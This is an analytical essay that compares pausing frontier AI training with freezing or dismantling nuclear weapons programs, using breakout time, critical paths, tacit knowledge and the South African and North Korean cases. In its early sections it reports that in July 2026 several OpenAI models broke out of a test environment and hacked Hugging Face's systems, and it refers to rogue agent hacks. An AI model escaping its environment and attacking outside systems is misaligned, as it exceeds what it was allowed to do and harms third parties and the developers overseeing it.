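# Breakout time and reversibility: pausing frontier AI compared with dismantling a weapons program

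## What breakout time means and why it matters for an AI pause

Breakout time is a measure from nuclear arms control. It is the time from a decision to abandon restraint until a country or firm reaches a stated forbidden result, such as enough material for one bomb or an AI model above an agreed limit. Restraint here means choosing to stop or limit work that the country or firm is able to do. Diplomats and legislators came to rely on the measure in the long dispute over Iran's nuclear program, because they could use it to estimate how long they would have to step in. It bears on artificial intelligence because AI developers have begun to pause parts of their own work, and the value of a pause depends partly on how quickly the developer could undo it. In the summer of 2026, two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, each stopped some training for a matter of weeks, as Nolan reported in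 *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

### Where the clock starts and stops

In the debate over Iran, the end point is usually 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to about 90 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. That is roughly enough for one bomb. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), engineers would still have to turn the uranium gas into powder, make a metal core from the powder, assemble the other components and fit the weapon to a missile.

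The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) gives two estimates from 2022. In March, a State Department official said Iran could enrich enough uranium for one bomb in as little as one week. In April, an official from the same department said the remaining steps to a device fit to test would take about one year. A warhead small enough for a missile would probably take longer. So "a week" and "a year" were both defensible answers to how close Iran was. Crisis Group, an organisation that works on preventing wars, lists confusing the time to enrich the uranium with the time to build a weapon first among five common misperceptions about breakout time.

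The end point also decides what counts as a change. Under the limits of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, the uranium for one bomb would have taken Iran at least a year and the other steps about a year too, and since the two could run side by side, a weapon was about a year off. By 2022 the first figure had dropped to a week while the second had hardly moved. Someone watching the uranium saw a fiftyfold fall, and someone watching for a weapon saw almost none. (Where the figures stand now, after the air strikes of 2025 and 2026, is unclear.)

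Breakout time starts with a decision that outsiders cannot see. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Response to Bulletin Iran article* considers a worst case in which Iran works in secret for four months on the other parts of a weapon before it makes any weapons-grade uranium. Inspectors would notice within a few weeks at worst once Iran diverted monitored uranium, but by then Iran would already have been working on the weapon for four months. Breakout time is therefore the most warning a rival can get.

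A short breakout time also doesn't show that a country intends to build a weapon. The Arms Control Association points out that every country has a breakout time, including countries with no interest in a bomb. Iran's fell from about twelve months to between three and six in the year to June 2020, but the State Department still judged that Iran had not decided to build a weapon.

AI has no agreed equivalent of the 25 kilograms. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use the amount of computation in a training run as an acknowledged proxy for danger. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives two reasons to be wary of any limit based on computation. The first is that developers can't reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. The second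 is that algorithms improve, so a smaller cluster of chips can achieve the same result each year. A limit on cluster size would have to fall to a third of its previous value every year to have the same effect. An estimate of AI breakout time therefore needs a date as well as the stated end point that a nuclear estimate needs.

### What a frontier developer works with

A frontier developer is a firm that trains models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. Its most expensive input is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run models. It also needs data (text, images and practice tasks for the model to learn from), code (the software and methods that turn data into a working model), and staff who know which methods work and how to keep a training run going when thousands of chips malfunction. Training produces a set of weights, the numbers that make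 up the model, and anyone who holds a copy of them can run it.

AI models are trained in stages. In pretraining, a model learns from a very large body of data. In reinforcement learning, it then improves by trial and error, receiving rewards for good results. The pauses of 2026 affected these stages separately.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of an AI pause between two rival powers, divides compute among three uses: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. All three run on the same chips, so a developer that pauses its capability research can leave every machine switched on, move the chips to serving customers or safety research, and later move them back.

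### What a pause can stop

The word "pause" covers several different acts. The narrowest is to hold back a release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this in August 2026 with a model named Astra because of its skill at cyberattacks. A developer that pauses only the release still has the weights and can keep using the model internally, including to help build the next one.

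A developer can also stop large training runs. In July 2026 several of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release for two weeks and held its largest planned run for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. Anthropic later delayed a different stage, the pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026).

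A pause could also cover capability research, which is harder to restrict because much of it consists of small experiments and thinking. The draft *International Agreement* would restrict this research along with large training runs, on the grounds that models improve through both more compute and better algorithms, so limiting only one would let progress continue through the other. If that is right, a firm that halts only its large training runs may resume from a better position than the one it stopped in. If models could already cause catastrophic harm or automate much of AI research, the draft would also require governments to control the running of existing models.

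Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for "pacing", by which he means slowing down enough for safety work to keep up. He says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this does not mean halting training, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic's version includes a 14-day wait before a new model may help improve the next, a rule that a firm could drop overnight.

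### Freezing, disabling, dismantling

Pauses differ in what they stop and how thoroughly they stop it. Arms controllers distinguish three degrees of thoroughness, which apply to AI with little adjustment.

| Degree | Meaning | In a uranium plant | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Equipment stands idle | Operators stop the centrifuges and leave them in place | Staff halt a training run and leave the chips installed |
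| Disablement | Someone removes parts so that it cannot run | Engineers take out piping or power supplies | Engineers take out the fast links that let many chips train one model |
| Dismantlement | Someone destroys or converts it | Crews break up the centrifuges and dilute the enriched uranium | The firm scraps its chips or erases every copy of the weights |

Scher and Thiergart favour something close to the middle row. They would restrict the flow of data in and out of each small group of chips, so that the group could still be used to answer customers' questions but could not usefully be combined with other groups to train a large model. The rows differ in reversibility, meaning how quickly, cheaply and quietly someone can undo the restraint. Quietness matters because a rival may more readily tolerate a restart that takes a month in full view than one that takes three months unseen.

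Rebuild time is the breakout time of a weapons program that a state has dismantled, counted to the first usable weapon unless stated otherwise. Restart time is how long a paused AI developer needs to return to its pre-pause pace of work.

### Years against weeks

A paused AI developer is usually contrasted with a state that has dismantled its arsenal. The state has to rebuild its plants, make the material again and find people who remember how, which takes years. The developer still has its chips, data, code, weights and staff, and can be back at work in weeks. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, draws a related contrast between a warhead program, which depends on rare materials and visible facilities that inspectors can visit, and AI, which depends on data, algorithms, compute and talent spread across the world economy.

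The comparison has some merit, but it is uneven because it sets dismantlement, the most thorough kind of stop for a weapons program, against a freeze, the lightest kind for AI. A country that only partly halts its nuclear work can also stay close to having the uranium for a bomb. By American assessments, Iran halted its weapons program in late 2003. Yet in May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran was probably less than a week from a bomb's worth of uranium, because it had since built up its enrichment plants and stockpile. An AI firm that had scrapped its chips, meanwhile, would have to wait for new ones to be made and installed.

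The two figures also have different endpoints. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer needs three weeks to get its teams and machines back up to speed, then four months to train and test a model above the agreed limit. Its restart time is three weeks, and its breakout time is more than four months. Only the breakout time should be compared with a rebuild time measured up to a finished weapon.

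Even a restart measured in "weeks" was uneven in the one case a developer has described in some detail. After the July incident, OpenAI restored a limited way for models to run code "fairly quickly", then went through its research workloads one by one. In mid-August, it still had to move a significant number of those involving Astra to more secure systems. OpenAI was choosing to return carefully, so this is weak evidence of how fast it could return if it were in a hurry.

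### Two conclusions from one fact

Suppose, though, that a paused developer really could be back within weeks. People draw two conclusions from this, and they point in opposite directions.

A developer or government that can undo a pause within weeks has less to lose by stopping on incomplete evidence, since it can resume if the alarm proves false. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, puts particular weight on having the option to stop if stronger evidence of danger arrives, which he calls "building the brakes", though he does not rest his case on quick reversal. A lab may also make up some of the lost time after a pause. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), compute keeps growing while a lab waits, so the lab passes each later level of capability faster than it otherwise would have.

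That growth is also the main reason to doubt the conclusion. Compute overhang is capacity that builds up during a pause and allows faster progress afterwards. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a commentary on a proposed pause between the United States and China, lists it as one of three ways an ineffective pause can leave the world worse off than no pause. The other two are using up political will and giving away a lead over rivals. The author still thinks a naive slowdown is probably better than nothing. It is unsettled whether a leading lab would lose its lead. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, that depends on whether the lab could jump straight to a much larger training run on its return and get a correspondingly stronger model. A short restart time makes it easier to resume, but it doesn't undo what competitors did in the meantime.

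The other conclusion is that rivals have little reason to trust such a pause. Whoever promises to pause can resume within weeks without building anything, so rivals can infer little from the promise about what will happen next month. In Gan's model, both countries gain if both pause, but each still has an incentive to advance in secret. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a milder version of this complaint about the summer's pauses. He told Nolan that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Stated policies can also change. Anthropic had once committed to pausing training if its models outran its ability to control them, and Axios reports that it rolled back that commitment in February 2026.

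Distrust matters because it can determine what the other side does. Carlsmith gives an example with two countries. If a country rushes to build superintelligence alone, the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent; if its rival gets there first, it is 60 per cent; if both hold back, it is 10 per cent. A country that expects its rival to rush has a strong case for rushing too, but if it expects its rival to wait, it may do better by waiting, even without a treaty to force it. With numbers like these, a pause may fail if neither country trusts the other to keep it, even if both intend to.

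The two conclusions can both be true because the first is about the side that pauses and the second is about the side watching it. Removing the links between chips, or giving another party partial control, would give a rival more reason for confidence but would also make a mistaken pause harder to end.

### Who has to judge, and in what order

Four parties need an answer, for different reasons. A firm considering a pause wants to know how long it can pause before falling behind. Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead", where a firm slows down but stays ahead, from dropping out of the race, where it accepts that it will fall behind. The firm's government has to decide whether to require every firm to pause at once. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without state support, so the government may also have to make a joint pause lawful. A rival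 firm must choose whether to match the pause or use it to catch up. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group that wants a worldwide halt, concedes that nobody can expect companies or countries to hold back for long if others do not. A rival state faces the same choice with more at stake and less access to the facts.

Whichever of them is asking, the work runs in roughly this order:

1. List what the halted program keeps: equipment, material, weights, records and people.
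2. Estimate how long it would take to resume, and to what end point.
3. Work out how long the paused side has to respond if a rival behind it advances in secret, which is the time that rival needs to draw level less the paused side's own restart time.
4. Decide whether a pause that is easy to reverse is worth trying on those figures.
5. Judge whether the other side will believe it, and how similar restraints have held up under pressure.
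6. Where belief is lacking, find ways to make resumption slower, dearer, more visible or dependent on someone else's consent.
7. Agree in advance how the pause ends, and what each side may do if it fails.

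## List what the halted program keeps

How long a halted program would take to resume depends on what it is missing. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists some of what a country needs for a first bomb, including enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists and chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, institutions that can run a large construction project, and somewhere to build and test the device. Much of the list would also fit an AI developer, with chips in place of uranium. Legal permission belongs on the list too, since a state may have to leave a treaty before it can resume openly, and a firm may need a government's consent.

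For each asset, the assessor asks whether the program still has it, who holds it, and how long it would take to replace. The answers typically differ a great deal between a state that has dismantled its weapons program and a developer that has only paused its training.

| Asset | Dismantled weapons program | Frozen AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce material or chips | The state has destroyed, diluted or sealed it | Chips are in place, probably busy with other work |
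| Plant | Crews have scrapped or converted it | Data centres are running, though another company may own them |
| Designs and data | Archives survive, perhaps with secret copies | The firm has its weights, code, data and logs |
| Skilled people | They have retired or taken civilian jobs | They are still on the payroll |
| Organisation | The government has disbanded it | It is intact |
| Money | The program needs a new budget | Customers are still paying |
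| Legal permission | A treaty forbids the work | The firm may not need any |

Who holds each asset matters because a developer that rents its data centre can't restart on its own schedule if the owner has let the machines to someone else. Counting only factories can also miss assets held elsewhere. When the US nuclear weapons agency refurbished its B61 bombs, it no longer made one critical material and failed to produce a substitute. It met its deadline partly by taking the material from other B61s it was dismantling, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

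The inventory should also record what a program has given up, rather than what it has promised to give up. *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2011) describes a hypothetical state that abandons its weapons and changes its mind a year later under new leaders. The state might already have decided to destroy its bomb material and enrichment plants, but it would hardly have had time to do so.

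### The longest chain

Breakout time is the length of the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, which engineers call the critical path. It is shorter than the sum of all the replacement times, because a program can work on several things at once, but longer than the slowest single item, because some steps have to wait for others. For example, nobody can shape a bomb's core before the metal is made. The figures below are invented.

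| Step | Waits for | Takes | Done by |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weapons program** | | | |
| Rebuild the enrichment plant | – | 36 months | Month 36 |
| Enrich uranium for one bomb | Plant | 6 months | Month 42 |
| Train new machinists | – | 18 months | Month 18 |
| Rebuild the assembly hall | – | 12 months | Month 12 |
| Make the core and assemble the bomb | Uranium, machinists, hall | 4 months | Month 46 |
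| **AI developer** | | | |
| Move chips back from customer work | – | 1 week | Week 1 |
| Reconnect and test the cluster | Chips | 2 weeks | Week 3 |
| Bring the training team back together | – | 3 weeks | Week 3 |
| Renew a government permit | – | 2 weeks | Week 2 |
| Train and test a model above the limit | Cluster, team, permit | 17 weeks | Week 20 |

The state's steps add up to 76 months, but it would have a bomb after 46. The developer's steps add up to 25 weeks, but it would have its model after 20. The first three of those 20 weeks are its restart time.

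Suppose the state had kept its assembly hall. Its breakout time would still be 46 months, because the hall was never on the longest chain. If it had kept enough enriched uranium for one bomb, as South Africa did when it gave up its weapons, its breakout time would drop to 22 months, and the machinists would become the bottleneck. The developer's breakout time is just as sensitive to its chips. If the developer had scrapped them and had to wait 40 weeks for new ones, it would need a total of 59 weeks.

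For example, the Pantex plant in Texas was due to start assembling refurbished W76 warheads in September 2007 but could not begin without a material code-named Fogbank. Waiting cost Pantex $24 million in the following fiscal year. GAO found that the new Fogbank factory had opened about a year late, and that the whole program was late by almost exactly the same amount.

### Degrees of irreversibility

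Dictionaries define "irreversible" as something that cannot be undone. Cliff and his co-authors, writing for VERTIC, a London institute that studies how to verify treaties, think no disarmament could meet that standard. They propose a scale based on how costly and difficult it would be to rearm. It has five levels, and each includes everything in the levels before it:

1. The state dismantles its warheads and stops making uranium and plutonium for weapons.
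2. It destroys the pits, the metal cores of the warheads.
3. It destroys all its highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, and lets inspectors monitor every nuclear site.
4. It eliminates the plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, including civilian ones.
5. It eliminates all its nuclear facilities, including power reactors.

The scale concentrates on bomb material because the longest chain of steps to rearming usually begins there. Cliff and colleagues argue that a state lacking only an assembly plant could rearm easily, while a state that had the plant but no way to make the material would face a major industrial task. They also note that closing enrichment plants achieves little while a large stockpile remains. They estimate times for only a few points on the scale. A state that had only taken its warheads off their missiles could put them back within hours or days. At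 the top of the scale, a hypothetical country that once had ten bombs might need a decade or more to rearm. These are informed judgements, and nobody has tested the upper one. A developer that halts training but keeps its chips and weights would sit below the first level, close to the state that stores its warheads beside the missiles.

*The Role of Verification in Supporting Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Muti, Christopher and Stott, 2023) treats one step as harder to undo than another if reversing it would take more time and resources. By this measure, diluting enriched uranium is harder to reverse than locking it in a sealed store, although both put it out of use. A whole program is harder to rank because modest steps can reinforce one another. For example, sealed uranium is a stronger restraint if the state has also scrapped its centrifuges and metal workshops. Inspectors also have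 more chances to notice a reversal if the state has to undo several measures.

*The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025) reviews criteria that add the difficulty of reversal and the likelihood of detection to time and cost. These four criteria don't always change together. Removing an asset that is off the longest chain adds no time, but it may still make a restart more expensive or easier to detect. No one has combined the four into a single score. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear material, can stop monitoring material once it is "practically irrecoverable". The paper reports that attempts to turn this phrase into technical criteria failed, partly because nuclear waste varies so much. A similar phrase would be at least as hard to apply to a model's weights. Erasing them would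 force a developer to repeat the whole training run, unless a copy survived.

### Unmaking the whole complex

Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats a nuclear weapons complex as a network of materials, skills, institutions and "meanings", by which he means the shared beliefs that make the weapons seem necessary. The network lasts only if people keep funding it, recruiting for it and persuading politicians that it matters. To make disarmament hard to reverse, a state has to let the connections between these parts break down.

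He borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, production stops but everything else stays in place, so resuming can be easy. In strong decline, the materials are gone, the people who knew how to do the work have left, and the remaining parts no longer work together. The AI pauses of 2026 were too short and partial to be more than weak decline.

Ritchie's most telling example is American nuclear testing. The United States carried out its last explosive test in 1992, and a presidential directive the next year required the government to be able to test again within 24 to 36 months. The weapons laboratories kept staff at the Nevada site, which ran exercises and maintained a list of retired testers to call on. But John Hopkins, a retired Los Alamos official, judged that testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed". A 2021 study by the Johns Hopkins Applied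 Physics Laboratory later concluded that the country would struggle to meet the deadline, because the test teams had dispersed and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse.

The government wanted to keep this ability and paid to do so, but much of it faded anyway. This is good evidence that readiness decays, but weaker evidence that a whole weapons complex would. Ritchie calls his analysis speculative because no established nuclear power has ever disarmed. When other parts of the American complex declined in the 1990s, Congress became alarmed and the government spent heavily to repair them. The time needed to resume testing also depends on the purpose of the test. Under a 2017 plan, the energy department allowed six to ten months for a simple test and 60 months for one that would develop a new capability.

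### Whether a second build is easier

Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, thinks irreversibility is a fiction. In *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament*, a talk published on his New Paradigms Forum website, Ford (2024) argues that people can rebuild whatever they once built from scratch, and that it would be "vastly easier that second time". Everyone now knows that a bomb is possible, and many people understand at least the basics of making one. He also doubts that irreversibility is always desirable. After the Cold War the United States kept some retired warheads in reserve, and he believes it would have cut its deployed arsenal much more slowly without them.

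Ford is right that a determined state can rearm, and Cliff and colleagues and Ritchie both accept this. But Ford also grants that the difficulty, duration and expense of rearming are matters of degree, and a rival needs to know all three to plan a response. He complains that reviving America's weapons infrastructure is "difficult, slow, and expensive", even though the country never disarmed. Knowing that a bomb is possible may save a state from dead ends, but the state still needs a plant and people to run it. According to Cliff and colleagues, a lack of expertise was still a key obstacle to Libya's program, even though Libya turned to the black-market network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

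His objection is stronger for AI. Because algorithms keep improving, a firm that deleted a model and waited might spend less on training its replacement than it spent on the original. Waiting does not make a dismantled weapons program comparably easier to rebuild, and its experts grow old in the meantime.

### Know-how in people's heads

The hardest asset to count is skill that nobody has written down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* distinguishes explicit from tacit knowledge, using definitions from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols and pass on in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is what they have not put into words, and perhaps cannot, so a newcomer has to learn it from someone who has it or by doing the work.

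MacKenzie and Spinardi used the idea in 1995 to question the common view that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons. Summarising their work in The Independent, they recalled that the Manhattan Project's physicists first expected the hard part to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Even with computer-controlled tools, making weapon parts takes skilled machinists who learned on the job. If designers and machinists died without training successors, anyone who later tried to build the weapons would have to reinvent part of the craft. Uninvention in this sense could take as long as the last generation of weapons workers lives.

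Fogbank is the best-documented case of such a loss. The United States made the material in the 1980s and kept few records of the process. It closed the factory in the 1990s and later dismantled everything except a small pilot plant. In 2000, when the weapons agency needed Fogbank again for the W76, almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left. Workers reconstructed the process from historical records, according to a Los Alamos article reported in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*.

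The agency planned to open a new factory in March 2005 and allowed two years for relearning the process. The factory opened about a year late. In March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches, and an emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time. The first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the overrun at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute, and $24 million that Pantex spent while it waited. The agency had already learned from an earlier warhead program that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often a false assumption.

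It is debatable how much of this was due to lost knowledge. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, reads GAO's findings as evidence of bad management. The agency had cut short its work at the pilot plant to fund other programs, and it put off developing a substitute until 2007. It did eventually succeed in making Fogbank again, and in answers the Center published, it maintained that the new material was at least as good as the old. Lost know-how made the job slower and riskier, but the measured delay was one year in a project that was expected from the start to take seven.

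Good records can prevent much of the trouble. The now-closed Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made thousands of pits, and its staff documented every process in detail. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) still uses those documents to guide its work. But the records did not replace the plant. Ritchie cites an official estimate from the 1990s that moving its capabilities elsewhere would take at least 12 years.

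An AI developer is closer to Rocky Flats than to Fogbank, because so much of its knowledge is already in files. Its logs record what went wrong in earlier runs, and its code and weights remain even if everyone who produced them leaves. Staff are most likely to lose the skills they practise only on very large runs, such as keeping thousands of chips working together, recognising early that a run is going wrong, and judging which results from small experiments will hold at full scale. A long ban on large runs would take away that practice, although staff who use the same machines to serve customers or do safety research would keep some of it. Old code could also need repair before it works on new chips.

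AI models can make up for some of the lost expertise. A developer that keeps its latest model can use it to explain old code, search the logs and write replacements for software that no longer works. Fogbank's engineers had no such help. A model may be less useful where the experts never recorded their reasons, because it would have only the incomplete files a new employee would have, but it could help staff run small experiments to work out the missing parts.

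The skills needed to make Fogbank and run nuclear tests at the Nevada site faded over a decade or more, so forgetting should barely delay a restart after a pause of weeks or months. Resignations could matter sooner, because an engineer who leaves a paused developer may take the know-how to a rival, much as some scientists from South Africa's weapons program later worked with the Khan network.

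## Estimate how long a nuclear weapons program would take to rebuild

South Africa, North Korea and Iran have each stopped nuclear work that had led to a bomb or could have led to one. South Africa took its weapons apart. North Korea left its plants idle in 1994 and let engineers disable them in 2007. Iran agreed in 2015 to shrink its enrichment program but kept it running. North Korea and Iran later went back on their agreements, so the time reversal took can be calculated from known dates. South Africa never restarted its program, so its rebuild time can only be estimated.

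### What South Africa destroyed and what it kept

South Africa built six nuclear devices and part of a seventh. All used a gun-type design, which fires one piece of highly enriched uranium down a barrel into another. A state can trust this design without a nuclear test, but each device needs a lot of uranium, 50 to 60 kilograms according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear security. Kelley, an American weapons engineer who examined the designs as an inspector in 1993, counts only five of the six devices as weapons in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020), because the other was fit only for an underground demonstration.

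On 26 February 1990, President F. W. de Klerk gave a written order to destroy South Africa's nuclear devices. Technicians could have disarmed the country sooner by first destroying half of every device, but de Klerk had them take apart one complete device at a time, so South Africa kept a deterrent until they reached the last one (Barletta and Ellington 1999, *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*). The final batch of uranium went back to the civilian Atomic Energy Corporation in September 1991, two months after South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states forgo nuclear weapons.

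According to Kelley, South Africa kept the rest of each weapon intact in storage until 1993 as a hedge. So for about eighteen months, it belonged to the treaty while owning a set of bombs that lacked only their uranium. Officials destroyed the program's papers between 17 and 23 March 1993, and de Klerk told parliament about the weapons on 24 March.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) made three main visits that year. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) gives their test of destruction: an item counts as destroyed if restoring it would be neither faster nor cheaper than redesigning or rebuilding it. This test is close to a definition of rebuild time, and the results were uneven.

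| Asset | What South Africa did with it |
|---|---|
| Uranium from the weapons | Melted it down and kept it |
| Gun barrels | Cut them up and stored the pieces |
| Tungsten parts that surrounded the uranium | Put many of them in storage |
| Machine tools | Cleaned them for commercial work |
| Pilot enrichment plant | Closed it in 1990 and then dismantled it |
| Test shafts in the Kalahari | Filled them with sand and concrete |
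| Weapon drawings and policy papers | Destroyed most of them |
| Computer codes and research on advanced designs | Paid them little attention |
| Staff | Let them find other jobs |

An estimate of rebuild time also depends on whether the state has hidden any material. In South Africa, inspectors had carried out more than 150 inspections by September 1993 and gone through thousands of the enrichment plant's operating records. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, says the plant had never precisely measured its waste, more than 270 cylinders of depleted uranium that held far more uranium-235 than all the highly enriched uranium did. A small error in accounting for that waste could have hidden a sizeable amount of bomb material. The inspectors eventually found it "reasonable to conclude" that South Africa's declared total was consistent with what the plant could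 have made.

Albright (2015), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa*, estimates that the country had more than 800 kilograms of highly enriched uranium when it joined the treaty, including 385 kilograms in the seven weapon cores. South Africa later used much of this stock as reactor fuel and to make medical isotopes. Albright estimates that 220 to 250 kilograms of unused uranium, enriched to 80 or 90 per cent, remained at the end of 2014.

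The Center for Public Integrity's *South Africa rebuffs repeated U.S. demands that it relinquish its nuclear explosives* reports that South Africa held about 220 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a former silver vault at the Pelindaba research centre, enough for half a dozen bombs. The old gun-type design would need more uranium per bomb, so the stockpile would make only four. President Obama asked South Africa in 2011 to turn the uranium into harmless reactor fuel, but President Zuma refused. South African officials told the Center that the material might have commercial uses one day, and that countries with thousands of warheads had no standing to complain about it. According to Polity's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024), a minister confirmed that year that the country still had a stockpile but said its enrichment level was classified.

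### The bomb that waited for its uranium

The program's history shows why the uranium matters so much. South Africa developed the gun and the enrichment plant in parallel through the 1970s. A small team began work on the gun in about 1972, fired a scale model in May 1974 and tested a full-size one in 1976. By mid-1977 the scientists had a complete device except for its uranium core. They planned to test it underground with depleted uranium, which behaves like enriched uranium mechanically but cannot explode. Soviet and American satellites spotted the test site, and South Africa abandoned it.

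Construction of the enrichment plant began in 1971. Stumpf dates its first stages to the end of 1974 and full operation to March 1977. The operators then waited ten months to draw off a first small quantity of highly enriched uranium, because the plant took that long to build up its full range of enrichment. In August 1979 a chemical reaction in the process gas shut the plant down, and it did not produce highly enriched uranium again until July 1981. By November 1979 the scientists had just enough to fit 55 kilograms into a second, smaller device. Getting that uranium had taken more than eight years from the start of construction, compared with about five years for the gun.

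It is less clear what held the program up after that. According to Stumpf, further devices followed at less than one a year, in step with the output of the enrichment plant. Kelley says that a dummy test in about 1982 revealed a serious safety defect, and that the program finished no complete device between 1982 and 1988. The IAEA dates the first fully qualified weapon a little earlier, to August 1987, and attributes the wait largely to demanding safety and security engineering. Albright's figures support Kelley on the main point, because they suggest that the program was not short of uranium. By the late 1980s South Africa had more highly enriched uranium than its weapons needed, and it diluted 92 kilograms of the best of it for use in power stations.

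The state could not complete its first device until it had enough uranium, and it could not complete the first weapon it considered safe to store and fly until it had done the necessary engineering.

### With the uranium and without it

There seems to be no published technical estimate of how long South Africa would need to rebuild. The Center for Public Integrity says only that the country has a "theoretical ability" to become a nuclear-armed state again. The program's dates allow a rough estimate if a second attempt would proceed at about the pace of the first.

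If South Africa used the uranium it still has, one to three years seems a fair estimate for building a crude device. The nearest precedent is the Circle factory, which the state arms company Armscor built in 1980 to take over weapons production from the scientists. It opened in May 1981 and completed its first device in December 1982, so going from an empty site to a device took just under three years. Armscor had a working design and could consult the people who had drawn it up, and a new team might not have either. But the scientists had built their second device in 1978, within about a year of the first, and a government in a hurry could use existing workshops. A weapon that met Armscor's later standards could take much longer, since Armscor needed nearly five more years to get from its first prototype to a qualified model.

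Without the uranium, South Africa would have to start with enrichment, and the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) reports that the country no longer has any enrichment capability. The first time, it took more than eight years from breaking ground on the plant to producing a single core. Some of the expertise outlived the program. Kelley found that the Somchem munitions plant near Cape Town had worked on parts for gas centrifuges, which are much more efficient than the technology South Africa had used. If that head start halved the time, the uranium would still take about four years. Rebuilding without the uranium would therefore take roughly four to nine years, and the gun could be ready well before the end of that period.

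A rival might get much less warning than these ranges suggest. The uranium at Pelindaba is monitored remotely around the clock from the inspectors' headquarters in Vienna, according to a government reply published by People's Assembly, a website that follows the South African parliament. Moving the uranium would raise an alarm, but building a gun and testing it with natural uranium might not. A government that did all the other work in secret and took the uranium last would then only need to cast and machine the core, which could take months or less.

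### North Korea restarts twice

North Korea's first bombs used plutonium, which forms inside uranium fuel as a reactor runs. Operators remove the spent fuel, let it cool, then dissolve it in a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium. North Korea signed the Agreed Framework with the United States in October 1994. Under the agreement, it shut down a small reactor at Yongbyon along with its fuel factory and reprocessing plant, and stopped building two larger reactors. In return, it was to receive fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs.

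This was strictly a freeze. Inspectors put seals and cameras on the equipment, but all of it stayed in place. About 8,000 spent fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for several bombs, also stayed. American technicians helped seal the rods in canisters. Under the agreement, the rods would leave the country only after work on the new power reactors was well advanced, and the work never got that far.

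After eight years, the freeze collapsed within weeks. In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, and the fuel oil shipments stopped. North Korea removed the seals in December and expelled the inspectors at the end of the month. The reactor was running again by the end of February 2003. North Korea later said it had finished reprocessing all 8,000 rods by the end of June, about six months after the inspectors left. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, visited in January 2004 and saw that the storage pond was empty, which confirmed that the rods were gone but not how much plutonium they had yielded. The date of the first usable weapon is harder to determine. North Korea declared that it had nuclear weapons in February 2005 and tested one in October 2006.

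The two large reactors, however, were only half-built, and their structures deteriorated badly during eight years of neglect. North Korea never finished either of them. The freeze did its most lasting damage to these unfinished reactors, which together would have made many times as much plutonium as the small one.

A second agreement, in 2007, went further. That November, North Korean crews began disabling the three main plants at Yongbyon while American experts watched. The crews cut cooling pipes at the reactor and began to unload its fuel, removed drive mechanisms at the reprocessing plant, and took tanks, furnaces and lathes out of the fuel factory. In June 2008 they blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras. American officials had wanted measures that would take about a year to reverse.

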